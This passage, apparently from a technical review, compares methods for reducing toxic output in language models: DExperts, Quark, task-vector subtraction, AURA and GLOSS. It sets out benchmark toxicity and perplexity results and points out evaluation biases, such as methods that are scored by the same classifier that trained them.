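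The table shows toxicity probability for the 10,000 web prompts from 2021 and for a set of story prompts that Quark had not trained on. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Web prompts | Story prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 |

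Quark's lead on the web prompts is less certain than it looks. Lu, Welleck and colleagues copied the DExperts score from the 2021 paper, but scored Quark's text with the version of Perspective available in early 2022. When Pozzobon and colleagues reran DExperts with a 2023 version of Perspective, its toxicity probability was only 0.02. Quark was also trained on Perspective's scores, so it learned to produce text that scores well on the same classifier later used to evaluate it.

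The published perplexities, 12.47 for Quark and 32.41 for DExperts, have a similar problem. They are evidently on different scales, since the study gives 11.31 for unsteered GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues had reported 25.45. Quark raised perplexity by 10% relative to its own baseline, and DExperts raised it by 27% relative to its own.

In paired comparisons on the web prompts, human judges found Quark's text less toxic in 14% of pairs and DExperts' in 10%, a small difference. On the story prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 16% of pairs and DExperts' in 7%. They also found Quark's text more fluent on the story prompts, in 38% of pairs versus 21%.

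Training had a clearer advantage in sentiment control. Quark gave negative prompts a positive continuation 46.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. The classifier that measured this had also supplied Quark's reward, but human raters also found Quark's text more positive in 32% of pairs and DExperts' in 18%.

Ordinary chat training also reduces toxicity. In the UniDetox study, the chat version of LLaMA2-7B without steering was less toxic on the disability prompts (0.26) than the pretrained version steered with the anti-only variant (0.35).

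Shao and colleagues took another route and trained models on hate speech that a language model had rewritten to be harmless. For the types of hate speech covered by the training data, the results were far better than those of DExperts:

| Model | Toxicity probability, unsteered | DExperts | Trained on rewrites | Dist-3, DExperts | Dist-3, trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
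| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Training reduced the variety of the models' text. Their Dist-3 scores were about half those of the unsteered models, which suggests repetitive or formulaic text. The toxicity scores are also biased in the method's favor, because Detoxify both helped choose the training rewrites and scored the trained models. An anti-expert contributed to the method's success, since the rewriting used soft contrastive decoding. The anti-expert ran only during rewriting, so it adds no computation when people use the finished models.

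### Subtracting weights instead of logits

A fine-tuned toxic model can also be used to change the base model's weights directly. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights a task vector. If θ stands for the base model's weights and θ⁻ for the toxic model's, the edited weights are

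θ − λ(θ⁻ − θ)

where λ sets the strength. If fine-tuning on toxic text raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, then λ = 0.5 would lower it to 0.46. The program makes this change to every weight, after which the edited model runs alone.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic. Subtracting the task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) from the original model reduced the share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 0.8% in a sample of 1,000, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic output and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

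For small changes, subtracting weights and subtracting logits should give nearly the same result. The approximation that Lu and colleagues use to justify UniDetox treats a model's log-probabilities as changing in proportion to its weights. Moving from θ to θ⁻ changes them by log P⁻ − log P, so moving a fraction λ in the opposite direction gives

log P − λ(log P⁻ − log P) = (1 + λ) log P − λ log P⁻

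This is the anti-only rule with α = λ.

The same study shows that the approximation does not hold in practice. For each model, Lu and colleagues tuned the task vector under the same perplexity limit as the anti-only variant. They also tested LM-Steer, which learns from toxic text how to shift the vectors that represent words inside the model. The table shows toxicity probability on the disability prompts and the strengths they chose.

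| Model | Unsteered | Anti-only | Task vector | LM-Steer | α, anti-only | λ, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.04 |

On LLaMA2-7B, the strength of logit subtraction, α, could be almost 40 times as large as the strength of task-vector subtraction, λ. The task vector had little effect at λ = 0.04, and stronger subtraction soon ruined the text. At λ = 0.14, perplexity reached 72.77 on LLaMA2-7B and 275.51 on Falcon-7B, but only 25.81 on OPT-6.7B. Changing the weights affects the computation in every layer, so side effects can build up. Subtracting logits changes only the final scores and leaves both models' weights alone, which is probably why α could be so much larger.

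OPT-6.7B is an exception, since the task vector gave lower toxicity than the anti-only variant and slightly lower perplexity (25.89 against 28.19). A task vector also adds no running time, but it has to come from a model with the same architecture as the base model, whereas DExperts can steer a large model with small ones.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) likewise found that plain task vectors did not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama 2 7B. Its explanation is that the toxic vector shares a component with vectors from other kinds of fine-tuning, so subtracting the whole vector harms general abilities. The proposed fix is to compare the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and subtract only what is unique to it. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.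 The expert in DExperts has a similar purpose.

### Neurons and subspaces

Other methods find and weaken the parts of a model that produce toxic text. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduces AURA, which tests how well each neuron distinguishes 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 harmless ones. Let c be the chance that a neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. If c is above 50%, AURA multiplies the neuron's output by 2(1 − c). A neuron with c = 75% keeps half its output, and one with c = 90% keeps a fifth. The change can be built into the weights, so it adds no computation at run time, and AURA has no strength setting to tune.

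On GPT-2 XL, AURA did somewhat better than DExperts. The toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.382 to 0.289 with AURA and to 0.321 with DExperts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 29.07 to 28.11 with AURA and rose to 30.55 with DExperts. Suau and colleagues considered only settings that raised perplexity by less than 2, so a stronger DExperts setting might have removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further.

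The AURA paper didn't test DExperts on larger models because the published experts use GPT-2's vocabulary. AURA cut the toxicity score from 0.382 to 0.180 on Falcon-7B and from 0.380 to 0.173 on Mistral 7B, and perplexity rose by less than one point on both.

AURA also added to the effect of instructions. On Falcon-7B-instruct, prompts with instructions to write harmless text reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and combining them with AURA reduced it by a factor of 2.35. AURA halved toxicity when the instructions were to write toxic text, although it failed against some prompts with instructions to be unethical and foolish. An anti-expert might strengthen an instruction in the same way, but Ashok and Póczos do not report combining the two.

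Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Projecting Out the Malice* that weakening individual neurons may not be enough to detoxify a model. Each neuron in a feed-forward block, one of the two main components of every layer, adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's internal state. A vector that promotes swear words when the multiple is positive can promote harmless words when it is negative, and vice versa. Other vectors can therefore combine to recreate what a deleted one contributed. When the researchers switched off the 500 most toxic vectors in a small Qwen3 model, its toxicity score fell by only 0.04.

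Their method, GLOSS, removes a whole set of directions instead:

1. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and finds the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs differ at each layer.
2. It converts each direction into the words it promotes most and keeps the directions with an unusually high share of words from a list of obscenities.
3. It combines these directions into one subspace and changes the feed-forward weights so that they can no longer write anything into it.

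Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on newer open models. Their tests did not include DExperts but did include a related method, SafeDecoding, which favors tokens that a safety-trained copy of the model makes more likely. The table shows toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. The reminder is a safety instruction, self-examination has the model check its own output for harm, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

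| Model | Unmodified | Reminder | Self-examination | DPO | SafeDecoding | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.392 | 0.339 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.242 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.359 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.322 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.276 | 0.291 | 0.354 | 0.228 |

SafeDecoding reduced toxicity more than the reminder did, but less than self-examination or GLOSS. On Qwen3 8B, it also raised perplexity from 10.60 to 14.95, while GLOSS raised it to 11.38. These results are only indirect evidence about DExperts, because SafeDecoding was designed to help chat models resist attacks rather than to make continuations less toxic. Self-examination did about as well as GLOSS without changing the weights, and slightly better on Qwen3 8B.

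GLOSS ranks directions by obscene words, so it may miss prejudice expressed in polite language. Removing a random subspace of the same size barely changed toxicity and made the text worse, which is good evidence that GLOSS finds something specific to toxic language.

### What an anti-expert still offers

The best-supported advantage of anti-experts is that they work on pretrained models that don't follow instructions. Researchers have measured this repeatedly on models that often produced more toxic text when asked for harmless text. This advantage matters less than it did in 2021, because developers now release instruction-tuned versions of most open models.

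Another measured advantage is that α controls sentiment smoothly. AURA has no such setting, and changing the strength of a task vector requires a new set of weights. It is unclear whether users need such fine control. An instruction can ask for slightly or very cheerful text, and none of the comparisons with prompting tested whether that gives less precise control than α.

The argument for leaving the weights unchanged is flexibility. Suau and colleagues point out that fine-tuning produces one model with one set of safety guidelines, although different communities may want different ones. With DExperts, each community could plausibly have its own anti-expert for the same base model. However, each could also have its own system prompt, which takes much less effort to write and much less compute to run.

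An anti-expert would make more sense for an attribute that people recognize but can't easily describe, since a few hundred labeled examples can replace a description. But nobody seems to have shown that an anti-expert trained on those examples does better than a current model with the same examples in its prompt. All five attributes in the Mistral comparison were easy to name.

The main objections to anti-experts also differ in how well researchers have tested them. Researchers have measured well how much computation the extra models add for every token. The evidence for the claim that steering damages long or carefully reasoned answers comes mostly from math tests of two related methods, classifier-free guidance and proxy-tuning. The main detoxification tests of DExperts stopped after 20 tokens, which is too short to show whether a small bias at each word would disrupt an argument several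 paragraphs long.
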